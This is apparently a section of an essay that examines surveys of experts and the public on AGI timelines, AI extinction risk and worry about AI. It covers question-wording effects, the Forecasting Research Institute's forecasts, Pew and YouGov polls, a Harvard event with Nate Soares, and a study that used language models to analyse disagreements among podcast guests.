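AI Impacts also tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In 2023 one group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

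Question wording also affected estimates of extinction risk. One group of respondents gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Any single figure quoted for what experts believe therefore partly reflects how the question was worded.

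"Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

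An 80% chance of arrival this century, with half of it falling before 2050, means roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the easy newspaper summary, "experts expect AGI in 2050", gives too early a date. To meet the definition, an AI also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that automated AI research but was a mediocre lawyer would not count, although it might be enough to start Good's loop. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

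### What the public worries about

People can worry about AI, or even fear extinction from it, without expecting an intelligence explosion, and the polls mostly measure worry.

The non-partisan Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Only 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. In a separate survey the year before, Pew found that 51% of the public but only 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited. In a 2025 poll by the company YouGov, 43% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race.

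Agreement rises further when pollsters ask what people should do about the danger. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter rules for AI, commissioned YouGov to ask 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seventy per cent agreed. The respondents had not been chosen for their concern about AI, but agreeing did not commit them to anything. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

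Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully agree with the statement, tell YouGov they are somewhat concerned, and tell Pew they are more excited than concerned. An advocate could cite the first two answers, and an AI company could cite the third.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 experts and 400 registered American voters. Respondents rated the likelihood and the harm of 18 dangers, from invasion of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the dangers as both likelier and more harmful than experts did. Both groups thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harm, but much worse if they happened. Voters were also more in favour of slowing AI down, and more than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage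 the risks.

The comparison is a useful early baseline, but its expert half is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers and offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part. The Transformative Futures Institute, where several members of the survey team worked, paid for the survey.

Wanting to slow AI down is also poor evidence that someone expects a fast takeoff, since people may want more time to protect jobs or write better laws. None of these polls asked how quickly AI would improve once it did its own research. To ask that, a pollster would first have to explain the feedback loop, as AI Impacts did, and the explanation might persuade some respondents.

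### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard the argument for extinction from AI at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and another 13 taking questions from the audience. Audience members answered the same survey questions on their phones before and after the event. The results cover the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed both surveys and whose answers could be matched.

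Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median rose from around 50% before the event to around 70% afterwards, a move of only one range, from "40–60%" to the next one up. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

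| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers' estimates changed most, and the self-described experts' estimates shifted slightly the other way. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so familiarity alone had not made people more or less worried. But 20% of ten experts is two people, far too few to show that knowledge makes people harder to persuade with Soares's arguments.

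The audience was a poor sample of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate at the start was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, but Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

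The survey had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. The two rounds were only about an hour apart, so outside news probably doesn't explain the change. But people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted, even anonymously, or may have returned to their old views within days. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk. Hoes and Gilardi had a stronger design because they could compare groups who had read different headlines. The survey is fair evidence that an hour of argument can change interested newcomers' views for an evening, but it included no question about an intelligence explosion.

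### Where the arguments diverge

The surveys record people's conclusions but not their reasons. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, drew on newspaper articles, social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identified three main debates about AI, one of which was whether to slow it down or speed it up. To study the arguments themselves, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared, and had language models break each guest's argument into its premises. The models then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for premises on which they contradicted each other.

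On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues counted only "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
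| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Present facts made up a much smaller share of these disagreements than of the guests' premises. Values also mattered less, as one would expect in a debate about human extinction. Values and definitions played a larger part in the same podcasts' arguments about AI companions.

Yann LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can improve its safety as they go and other AI systems can defend people against dangerous ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and he argues that humanity would get no second chance after losing control. In the models' analysis, four of their other disagreements came down to whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. That question is largely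 about the speed of takeoff, and both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

The method is limited because Fridman chose the guests and people talk differently on a podcast than in a technical paper. The models also had to supply premises the speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of the premises about values, so they may have missed some moral disagreements or invented some agreement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the models summarised the arguments accurately, but their check did not test the later step of deciding which disagreements were fundamental.

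An earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, supports the main result. The experts had many chances to reveal a conflict of values, but they too disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. By the end they understood each other's reasons, though hardly anyone had changed sides.
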